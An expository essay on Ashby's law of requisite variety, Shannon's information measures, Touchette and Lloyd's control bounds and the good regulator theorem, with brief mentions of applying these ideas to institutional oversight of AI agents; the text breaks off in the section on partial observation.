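# Requisite Variety and the Capacity of Institutions to Control Fast Automated Systems

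## Regulation, disturbance and variety

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. Much of it deals with regulation, such as how a body keeps its temperature steady or how a pilot keeps an aircraft level in gusty air. Its best-known result about regulation is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Under this law, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, later built a theory of organisation on it. Information theorists have since defined a related measure called empowerment, which is roughly how many outcomes an agent can reliably bring about.

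This work relies on a few terms with exact meanings. Most of them can be introduced with one example, a tank of warm water.

### Two water baths

A laboratory water bath is a tank with a heater and a thermostat, which should keep the water between, for example, 36 and 37 °C despite draughts and people adding cold water or cold flasks. Ashby imagines choosing between two models to buy. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances and then looks at the temperature records. He can work out from model A's record what heat or cold reached the bath. He prefers model B because he can't work this out from its record.

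It's a slightly roundabout way to judge a thermostat. Most people would just say that B's temperature stays put. But the roundabout version carries over to cases with no thermometer in them. If you sit in an air-conditioned room with the blinds down and can tell that the day outside is getting hotter, the air conditioner is failing. A family with a skilled breadwinner can pass through hard times without noticing them, and the family of an unskilled one will notice. In each case, Ashby argues, a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the thing that needs protecting. (Variety gets an exact definition below; for now, read it as "range of differences".)

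A flat temperature record isn't enough to show good regulation. The temperature of a bath stuck at 50 °C also carries no information about the draughts, so Ashby requires the range to be both narrow and right. The test must also include some disturbances, or a bath with no thermostat would pass. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) defines a regulator as good when the measured output is simpler to describe with the regulator switched on than with it switched off.

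A system can block disturbances passively or by responding to each one. A tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without the tortoise doing anything. The shell provides buffering, which absorbs part of the disturbances' variety with no action by the regulator. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. The theory is mostly about this second, harder case.

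### Disturbance, response, table and outcome

Ashby uses four letters for the parts of any such situation.

The outcome, E, is the value of an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive or to count as well run. Examples are the temperature of the bath and the angle between a cyclist and the vertical. The limits differ between systems, since a cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet. Ashby assumes throughout that somebody or something has already settled which values are acceptable.

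D is the disturbance, any event that would push the outcome out of its limits if the regulator did nothing. R is the regulator, whatever selects responses to disturbances to keep the outcome within limits. T is the table, or environment, which turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome. It covers everything the regulator must take as given. For the water bath, T is the physics of the tank and its heater.

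Ashby presents regulation as a game played on a table of letters. D first picks a row, R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose that only outcome a is acceptable. If R always plays α, D's moves 1, 2 and 3 lead to outcomes b, a and c, so D's choice determines the outcome. If R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, the outcome is always a. Someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell which moves D had made, as with model B's flat record.

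With this table, R can just as easily force b every time, or c. This connects regulation with control, because if a controller, C, sets the target and R is a perfect regulator that obeys C, then C gets the chosen outcome whatever D does. In *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), C, R and E together make up the organism or "system", while T is its environment. R draws the information it needs from both C and D, since it must respond to the target as well as the disturbance.

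D and R can be far more complex than they are in a three-by-three game. Ashby's example is a railway signalman with several trains arriving at once. D is the whole pattern of arriving trains, R is a pattern of signals and points, and the acceptable outcomes include "no collision". The scheme does require care in drawing the boundaries. If T has some fault of its own, such as a fluctuating mains voltage, the fluctuation belongs in D, and Ashby warns that relabelling it does not remove it.

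The order of play is also idealised. R moves before anything has happened to E, whereas a real thermostat does not detect a cold flask until the water has started to cool.

### Variety

The variety of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it. A string of twelve letters made up only of a, b and c has a variety of three.

The variety of a set depends partly on which elements the observer can distinguish. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can stand in eight positions, giving 64 combinations. A distant observer who can't tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36, because "left up, right down" looks the same as "left down, right up". Similarly, listing every possible cause of a cold bath gives a huge number of disturbances, but counting only the temperature drops that call for different heater settings gives a small one. According to *What is a Systems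 Approach?*, Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and a real application is valid only if the count is sound.

Variety can also be measured in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the count. A choice between two things is 1 bit. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits, because 2 to the power 5.7 is about 52. This is useful because independent varieties then add instead of multiplying. If one person can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and another can tell only male from female (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into 16 classes (4 bits).

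The real variety of a set is often smaller than it first seems, and this reduction is called constraint. British traffic lights have three lamps, each of which can be on or off. That would allow eight combinations, but the lights use only four, so their variety is 2 bits rather than 3. Constraint also makes prediction possible. An anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of a plane only because the plane can't jump from one point in the sky to another. Ashby suggests that an organism can adapt only as far as its world is constrained.

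### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Variety gives the same weight to a daily event and a once-a-century event. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied measures that take probability into account, and three of them recur in the literature on requisite variety.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty of a variable, in bits. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each value and the sum runs over all possible values. When all n values are equally likely, H equals log₂ n, which is the variety in bits. When one value is certain, H is zero. In Ashby's example, the four traffic-light combinations last 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist who arrives at a random moment meets them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08. The entropy is therefore 1.63 bits, less than the variety, which is 2 bits.

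**Mutual information** is the number of bits that an observer learns about one variable by seeing another. It equals the entropy of the first variable minus the uncertainty that remains about it once the second is known. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1000 binary symbols a second, 0s and 1s equally often, and 1 in 100 arrives wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. Shannon uses an extreme case to show that the number of correct symbols doesn't measure the information transmitted. If the line carried nothing and the receiver tossed a coin for each symbol, half the symbols would still be right.

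Suppose that each hour one of four equally likely events happens to a water bath, two that warm it and two that cool it, so that D has an entropy of 2 bits. If each event changes the temperature in a distinguishable way, the temperature record and the disturbances share 2 bits of mutual information. If the record distinguishes only warming from cooling, they share 1 bit. If the record is perfectly flat, they share none. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) describes the regulator's job as minimising the mutual information between the protected component and its environment.

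A bath whose temperature drifted at random, with no relation to the draughts, would also score zero, so a zero score isn't enough to show successful regulation. It's safer to look at the entropy of E and at whether its values are acceptable.

**Channel capacity** is the most information, in bits per use or per second, that a channel can carry reliably. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between input and output over all input distributions. A teletype with 32 equally long symbols carries at most 5 bits per symbol, so at ten symbols a second its capacity is 50 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired at rates below capacity, usually with some delay, and that no coding can do this at rates above capacity.

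Ashby calls any two points a channel if the state of one drives the state of the other, whether or not a wire connects them. By this definition, a regulator is a channel from disturbances to responses, and its capacity limits how much it can regulate.

Ashby used Shannon's measures more carefully than many later writers. The measures need a complete list of possibilities with probabilities that add up to one, and for a continuing process they also assume that it has settled into a steady pattern. Telephone engineers can usually meet these conditions, but biologists often can't, and Ashby warned that a slight change in the assumptions can turn a statement from "rigorously true to ridiculously false". The probabilities are even harder to obtain for a ministry or a stock exchange, so an entropy for the disturbances it faces will usually be a guess.

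### Why one theory for organisms, machines and economies

Ashby (1903–1972) took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and worked as a psychiatrist from 1930. His daughter Jill Ashby's *Biography* describes the journal he kept from 1928 for the rest of his life, in which he worked out theories about the brain that were unrelated to his daily duties. In 1948, at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester, he finished the homeostat, a machine made from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb control units that could restore its own balance after a disturbance. He noted the need for variety in October 1952 and had a proof of the law of requisite variety by February 1953.

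By then he had decided, at his father's suggestion, to write an introduction to cybernetics for physiologists, psychologists, sociologists and others outside the field. The book requires no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. In the preface, he says its purpose is to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity".

Ashby bases his case for a single theory on the kind of question asked in cybernetics, which concerns what a thing does, regardless of what it is made of. He also asks about everything a system could do, whereas scientists in other fields tend to ask about the one thing it did. An earlier biologist would ask where a fertilised egg gets the energy to grow into a rabbit. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish. The same kind of question makes sense for a machine or an economy.

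He also had a practical reason. Engineers described automatic control in terms drawn from the autopilot, and physiologists described the cerebellum in terms drawn from the dissecting room, so neither could easily see what the two had in common. The rule of varying one factor at a time, which scientists had accepted for a century, also breaks down on systems whose parts all affect each other. His examples of such systems were the cerebral cortex, the ant-hill and the human economy.

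Ashby wrote that one branch of science can only give suggestions to another, and he didn't claim that a law about brains proves anything about economies. That seems about right, because the definitions carry over, but nature fixes the limits of a mammal's body temperature, while people disagree about what an economy's essential variables are. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences", and counts the economist Herbert Simon and Stafford Beer among the many people Ashby influenced.

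### Measuring control, and having enough of it

Control could be measured by counting responses or by channel capacity, but it isn't obvious that these measure the same thing, or that either can be calculated for a system much larger than a water bath.

The other question is whether institutions have enough control over what they are supposed to regulate, especially automated systems that act faster, and in more ways, than people can follow. Counting formal powers could mislead, because a government agency may have fifty sanctions in its statute and only ever use two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will in fact do, and holds that effective variety must match the environment.

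*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to the oversight of AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. It argues, without claiming a proof, that an audit alone is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents, because an audit acts once and the fleet keeps producing new behaviour. The paper's more useful point may be that a legal requirement becomes an essential variable only when somebody can measure it, has a channel through which to sense it, has a rule for deciding what the reading means, and can intervene when the reading is bad. Many legal requirements would not meet the first condition because nobody can measure them.

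## The law of requisite variety

In the three-by-three table above, R sees D's move and can then force a, b or c at will. Other tables give R less control. Ashby's next one gives D five moves and R four.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ | R plays δ | Moves that give a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | any but α |
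| 4 | d | b | a | b | only γ |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | only β |

R can always get a or d, because every row contains both. R can't always get b, because rows 2 and 3 don't contain it. If the target is c, R always loses.

One of Ashby's exercises has the same structure. A butler knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner, but not which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two of these drinks are enough to satisfy whichever guest comes, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B.

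To find a general limit, Ashby at first leaves out such convenient cases and considers only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In these tables, if D changes its move and R does not, the outcome always changes.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ | Play for fewest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, giving k |
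| 2 | k | e | f | α, giving k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, giving k |
| 4 | b | b | b | any, giving b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α or γ, giving c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α or β, giving h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, giving j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, giving j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, giving h |

Suppose R has no particular target and just wants as few different outcomes as possible. R answers 1 with γ and gets k. The γ column can't contain another k, so R has to change columns to get k again, which it can do twice, by answering 2 with α and 3 with β. Now k has appeared in all three columns, so any answer to 4 must give a new outcome. The same limit applies to every outcome, so each can cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes.

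In the general case, R picks one cell in each of r rows, and the picked cells contain v different outcomes. Each outcome can fill at most c of those cells, one in each of the c columns. So r is at most v × c, and v is at least r/c.

In this table, R can't reduce the outcomes to three. Row 4 contains only b. The letters in row 5, c and q, appear in no other row. Rows 1, 7 and 9 share no letters with each other or with rows 4 and 5, so they need three more outcomes. The best play, in the last column, leaves five outcomes: k, b, c, h and j. R could have reached three if rows 4 to 6 had repeated a new letter in the diagonal pattern that k makes in rows 1 to 3, and rows 7 to 9 had done the same with another new letter. The bound r/c is the best result that any table of that size could allow.

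### The law in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. This is the usual form of the law of requisite variety:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, in bits. In the nine-row game, V(D) is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and V(R) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The outcomes must then have a variety of at least 1.58 bits, which again corresponds to three outcomes.

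A regulator that always makes the same move leaves as many outcomes as there are disturbances. One with two moves can at best halve that number, and one with three can at best cut it to a third. Ashby concludes that if the disturbances stay the same, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D is the set of disturbances.

Ashby also proves a version of the law that uses entropies instead of counts, for a regulator that works continuously against disturbances that may be common or rare. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about R's response once the disturbance is known, and the other terms with a bar work the same way.

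1. The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever of them comes first in the sum, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. The ban on repeats within a column becomes a condition on entropies. For someone who knows R's move, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
3. Putting step 2 into step 1 gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
4. The right-hand side is the joint entropy of R and E, which can't exceed H(R) + H(E).
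5. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The bath from the previous section, with four equally likely events (2 bits), shows the effect of the extra term, H(R|D). Suppose the heater has two settings and uses them equally often, so that H(R) is 1 bit. If a fixed rule links each event to a setting, H(R|D) is zero and the temperature has an entropy of at least 1 bit. If the heater switches at random, H(R|D) is also 1 bit, so it cancels H(R) and the minimum entropy rises to 2 bits. Varied responses don't help unless they depend on the disturbance, so a regulator needs information about the disturbance as well as a range of responses. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance.

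They also warn that the entropy form suits a process that repeats many times in independent trials. For a single event, or for trials that affect each other, they recommend the plain count. Most crises a government faces are probably closer to a single event.

### Buffering

Ruling out repeated outcomes kept the proof simple, but outcomes often repeat in real environments, as they do in the five-row table above. If R always plays α in that table, D's five moves produce only three outcomes (b, a and d), even though R has done nothing to reduce the number.

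Ashby extends the law by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can then cover k × c rows instead of c, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With k = 2, a nine-by-three table could allow two outcomes, since 9/6 is 1.5 and the number has to be whole. In bits, the law becomes

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where K = log₂ k is the buffering. The entropy form changes in the same way, to H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

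For example, suppose a water bath faces 16 distinguishable disturbances (4 bits) and has four heater settings (2 bits). Without buffering, at least four different temperatures will occur. If an insulating jacket makes pairs of disturbances lead to the same temperature at any given heater setting, the buffering K is 1 bit and the minimum falls to two temperatures. If a thicker jacket does this for groups of four disturbances, K is 2 bits, and the same four settings could be enough to hold one temperature.

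*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) lists buffering alongside feedforward (acting before a disturbance does damage) and feedback (correcting the damage afterwards). Only feedforward and feedback require a variety of actions. The paper takes a fuller inequality from Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979), with one term each for the disturbances, the actions, the buffering and the regulator's lack of knowledge, which is H(R|D) in the derivation above.

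The law also gives a figure for requisite variety itself. If the regulator succeeds, every outcome lies in the acceptable set, so V(E) can't be larger than the variety of that set. Therefore

V(R) ≥ V(D) − K − V(acceptable outcomes)

A bath with 4 bits of disturbances, 1 bit of buffering and two acceptable temperatures (1 bit) needs at least 2 bits of responses, or four heater settings. The requirement falls if there are fewer disturbances, if the system absorbs more of them, or if someone agrees to accept a wider range of outcomes.

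### Shannon's correction channel

Shannon proved a close relative of the law in 1948, as Theorem 10 of his *Mathematical Theory of Communication*. In the theorem, a message travels over a noisy line, and an observer who sees both the input and the output sends corrections to the receiver over a separate correction channel. The theorem gives the capacity that the correction channel needs.

The line in the previous section carried 1000 binary symbols a second with 1 in 100 wrong, and lost 81 bits a second. Shannon calls this loss the equivocation, the uncertainty about the original message that remains for someone who has seen the received one. The smallest correction channel that can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors has a capacity of 81 bits a second. About ten symbols a second are wrong, so the corrections take roughly eight bits each. They need that many to identify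 which symbols to change.

Shannon's proof that a correction channel with too little capacity cannot correct all errors has the same form as the law. The uncertainty that remains after correction is at least the equivocation minus the entropy of the correction signal. Ashby matches noise to disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message has zero entropy because regulation aims to "transmit" a constant. The regulator's channel capacity therefore limits how much disturbance it can counteract, just as the correction channel's capacity limits how much noise it can correct.

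Later writers describe the link between Ashby's law and Shannon's Theorem 10 in different ways. The Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls the theorem an "isomorph" of the law, meaning that the two have the same form. *What is a Systems Approach?* calls the law a restatement of the theorem, and Girolami and colleagues call it a generalisation. Each description fits only half of the theorem. Shannon also proved that a big enough correction channel will work, given suitable coding. Ashby's law has no such guarantee, because a regulator, unlike an engineer choosing a code, has to work with a given table of outcomes, which may contain no winning moves.

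### "A regulator must match its environment"

The law is usually stated in a stronger form, in which the controller must have at least as many states as the thing it controls. Fischer (2018) gives this phrasing in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states it for an "active controller" and gives the example of a robot that handles four types of screw and needs more variety to handle six. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly requires that effective variety match the environment.

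The law requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces only when there is no buffering and exactly one outcome is acceptable. Then K and V(acceptable outcomes) are both zero, so V(R) must be at least V(D). In every other case, the law requires less variety.

F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn make the point about buffering in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, and give a bacterium as a counterexample. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in an environment with many kinds of danger and opportunity. It doesn't need a separate response to each poison because moving about blindly is normally enough to escape.

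The example counts against the slogan, but a defender has two replies. The first is that the bacterium moves repeatedly, and two actions over twenty steps already make about a million different sequences. The second is that disturbances can be counted differently. *What is a Systems Approach?* counts them as distinct only if they need different responses, so the bacterium faces just two, one for each action, and the slogan is true again. However, it is true only because of how the disturbances are counted. Most of the work of applying the slogan to a real organisation would be finding out first which problems can share a response.

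Heylighen and Joslyn also advise maximising a system's internal variety, because the disturbances it might face are unlimited. This advice seems hard to reconcile with their own example of the bacterium. Extra responses take resources to build and maintain, and a thicker jacket may take fewer than a more elaborate heater.

The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville went further than the slogan, with a corollary, quoted by Fischer, that the varieties of controller and controlled must "be the same". He argued that control runs both ways, since a thermostat's switch affects the heater and the heater's warmth affects the switch, so either can count as the controller. That may describe a thermostat well, but equal variety doesn't follow from the game, because an extra column in R's table never hurts R, who can ignore it.

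The popular wording of the law also treats all responses alike, whatever their scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* addresses this with a multiscale version. The writer who introduced a reprint of Ashby's *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968) found that the many later references to the law either had little to do with what Ashby wrote or completely distorted it. That judgment is harsh, but the popular wording does drop two terms from the inequality.

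### Whether the law is a tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the concept is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good options when they design controllers. He accepts it as one strategy among others, suited to certain control problems.

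Ashby had already granted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". No new device or circuit could overturn it, because it concerns how letters can fit into a rectangular table, and experiments can only supply the table. He compared it with the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't.

Physicists sometimes ground the law in thermodynamics. Girolami and colleagues describe it as essentially a formulation of the second law, which says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. The two laws may well coincide when R and D are physical systems with physical entropies. But the proof about rows and columns uses no physics, so the law of requisite variety would also hold for a card game.

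Ashby thinks the law is useful for systems too large for intuition, though he admits that it is "trite in the simple cases". In one such case, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He compares the law to the limits that Ronald Fisher found in statistics and Shannon in telephone engineering. Before then, people assumed that a cleverer person could always get more information out of the same data or send more down the same wire. Once they knew that there was a maximum, the sensible aim was to get close to it. Similarly, an economist with a fixed capacity, however clever, has to choose which parts of the economy to regulate.

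Ashby's most striking example is less convincing. He writes that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He adds that only the future can test this, and that the statement's chief virtue is that it is "exact and uncompromising". But the figure depends on who counts as the regulator. If the regulator includes the officials and police who carried out the orders, its capacity was far larger than one person's.

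Dewhurst seems right that the theorem can't be evidence about any actual regulator, but an investigator can use it to decide what to look for. The claim that an agency lacks requisite variety is a factual one. It depends on estimates of how many distinct problems the agency faces, how many of them resolve themselves, what results would be acceptable and what the agency can do. If an apparently underpowered regulator succeeds, the theorem still holds and at least one of those estimates is wrong.

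### Enough variety and still no control

The nine-row game shows that a regulator may be unable to reach the floor. A smaller table shows that a regulator can have more moves than the disturbance and still achieve nothing.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | d | e | f |

R has three moves against D's two, but the outcome still changes whenever D changes its move, because the rows of the table have no letter in common. The law's lower bound on the variety of outcomes, V(D) − V(R), is 1 − 1.58 = −0.58 bits. Variety can't be negative, so the law places no limit on R here.

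*What is a Systems Approach?* reverses the inequality, stating that V(E) is no greater than V(D) − V(R). This turns a minimum for V(E) into a maximum, which would guarantee a level of control. The paper then concludes that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances will counter them perfectly, which the two-row table disproves.

Girolami and colleagues use the example of a car. If a person steps into the road, the driver should brake, and if rain starts, the driver should switch on the wipers. The driver must be able to reach the desired state, "safety", from each disturbance, and the number of reachable states doesn't show whether that is possible. Fifty radio presets would give a car plenty of variety, but without brakes the driver couldn't stop for the person. Even with the right controls, the driver has to see the person in time.

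So the law can show that a regulator will fail. It can never show by itself that one will succeed.

### Four hundred disturbances and three rules

Ashby thought large systems are hard to regulate mainly because they tend to face more varied disturbances, not because of their size itself. A regulator with too little capacity for these disturbances can lower its standards, which he calls a somewhat trivial solution, or add capacity. If neither is possible, it can succeed only if the disturbances are constrained, so that their real variety is smaller than it first appeared.

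Ashby's main example is again the water bath. In any minute, one of three things may happen to it: a cold draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or somebody puts a cold object in it. Each has its own correct response. Over a year, the bath might meet a sequence of some 400 of these events, which he treats as a single "Grand Disturbance". If any event can follow any other, there are 3^400 possible sequences (about 7 × 10^190, or 634 bits). For full regulation, the bath must be able to produce at least as many different year-long responses.

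Nobody could write out a list with one entry for every possible year. The bath doesn't need one, because every event in the sequence comes from the same set of three. A machine with three rules will do:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Cold draught | α |
| Sunshine | β |
| Cold object | γ |

Over a year, this machine can produce any of the 3^400 responses, so it satisfies the law. Its designer needs only 4.75 bits to choose one of the 27 ways to assign three responses to three events.

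The constraint here is that the same kinds of event keep coming back. Their order could still be as random as the tosses of a coin, which has a variety of 2 on each toss and 64 over six tosses. If each minute instead brought three new kinds of trouble, 400 minutes would call for 1200 rules.

A long run also needs its own standard of success, because the results of single events don't combine in any fixed way. In Ashby's example, winning on one of three lottery tickets is a good result overall, but being acquitted of one of three murders is a bad one. A bath that kept its average deviation under half a degree might still have killed a culture of cells in a single lapse, so its owner has to decide beforehand whether such a lapse would make the run a failure.

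The three rules work only while the list of events is complete and each event keeps the same correct response. If somebody pours hot water into the tank, the machine has no rule for it and cannot write one, so a designer would have to notice the failure and add a fourth.

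## What a regulator must know

A water bath with a rule for each of three events must still detect which event has happened. If its sensor can't distinguish a cold draught from a cold flask, the bath will sometimes give the wrong response even though it has the right one available. The entropy form of Ashby's law already accounts for this through the term H(R|D). Later work examines how much a regulator must know, and whether it must contain a model of what it regulates.

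### One bit of information for one bit of control

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act blindly, as a hand brake does, with feedback controllers, which sense a system's state and choose an action to suit it. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

For each bit a controller learns about a system's state, feedback can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The bound is ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C), where X is the system's state before the controller acts and C is the controller's own state, which determines its action. ΔH(closed) is the entropy that the feedback controller removes, measured as the system's entropy before the action minus its entropy afterwards. ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any action could remove without feedback, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between X and C.

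Their simplest example is a system with two states, such as a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. A controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. The switch has an entropy of 1 bit. A blind controller can't reduce this, because flipping only exchanges two equally likely positions, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller with a perfect sensor gains 1 bit of information. It flips the switch if it is up and leaves it if it is down, so the switch always ends up down. This removes 1 bit of entropy, the most the bound allows.

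If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time. That leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is the amount of information the sensor supplied. A sensor that is wrong half the time supplies no information. One that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one, because the designer can reverse the controller's rule.

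The controller needs information here only because neither of its actions brings the switch to the same position from both starting positions. If it had a button that set the switch to "down" from either position, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring the switch's position.

Information doesn't guarantee better control. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a switch down, the switch starts up 10% of the time, and the sensor that reads its position is wrong 10% of the time. The sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but a controller that always obeys it will leave the switch up 10% of the time, which is no better than doing nothing.

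The proof treats a feedback controller as a collection of blind controllers, one for each sensor reading. After a reading, only the states consistent with it remain possible, and their average entropy is H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then acts on those states as a blind controller would, so it can remove at most a further ΔH(open).

This argument depends on what "the best result without feedback" means. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd define it as the largest entropy reduction from any starting distribution, which may differ from the system's actual one. A dial with four positions and two buttons shows why the difference matters.

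| Dial's position | After button A | After button B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

If all four positions are equally likely, the dial has an entropy of 2 bits. Pressing either button blindly merges two positions and removes only 0.5 bits. A sensor that shows whether the dial is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3) provides 1 bit of information. With it, the controller can press A for the lower half and B for the upper, so the dial always ends at 0. This removes 2 bits, more than the sum of the 0.5 bits removed blindly and the 1 bit from the sensor. But if the dial starts in the lower half, button A alone removes a full bit. With that figure for ΔH(open), the bound is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the controller reaches.

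If we treat the starting state as the disturbance and the final state as the outcome, this bound is the entropy form of Ashby's law again, with ΔH(open) replacing the buffering K. Unlike K, ΔH(open) can be negative, because some systems become less predictable whatever the controller does. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a short formula that can produce chaotic sequences of numbers. At one setting, each step multiplies a small uncertainty by about 1.5. To keep the value within a given interval, a controller must therefore measure it to within about two thirds of the interval's width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to this limit, while one whose sensor added random noise did noticeably worse.

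The bound covers only a single action, and extending it to many actions by adding up the information at each step gives a very weak result. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) explains that the sum leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, so some strategies can exceed it. The bound also measures only how spread out the results are, not whether they are the right ones. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which include the square of the distance from a target.

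### The good regulator theorem

The bound also implies that if something removes more entropy from a system than any blind action could, it must have information about that system. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) connects this to the wider question of whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must be modelling its environment.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argued that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, thirty years before Touchette and Lloyd's work. Conant and Ashby wrote that people had regarded model-making as optional, and that their theorem made it compulsory. Someone designing an airport traffic controller could therefore start by modelling the airport without worrying that the work would be wasted. Similarly, a brain that regulates well for survival must form models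 of its environment.

The theorem itself is more modest. It concerns Ashby's game, with the system's state in place of D's move. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes chooses α and sometimes β in the same state, where the two responses lead to different outcomes. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only responses that lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

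John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He objects mainly to the word "model", because any function of the state counts as one. A regulator that merely copied the state would qualify. The three-rule bath also qualifies, although nothing in it represents water, heat or the weather. A regulator that always gave the same response could qualify too, if that response were the best one for every state.

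The word "every" in "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is also wrong. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. The theorem concerns only a regulator's behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that it gives no information about the regulator's internal structure, except that the structure must be able to produce that behaviour.

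A commenter on that post objects that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature its user chooses "without modelling or learning anything". Conant and Ashby knew about such devices and considered them inferior. A regulator that responds only to errors can't act until an error occurs, so it can't reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. A cow's brain has a centre of this kind, which makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but the cow uses this error control only as a reserve. When icy air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

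This seems a fair defence of sensing causes where possible. It doesn't support the claim about models, because the cow might have only a fixed reflex that warms its muscles when its skin gets cold.

### Partial sight and memory

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's full state. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the example in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where the system's state is a string of ten bits and the regulator can see only five.

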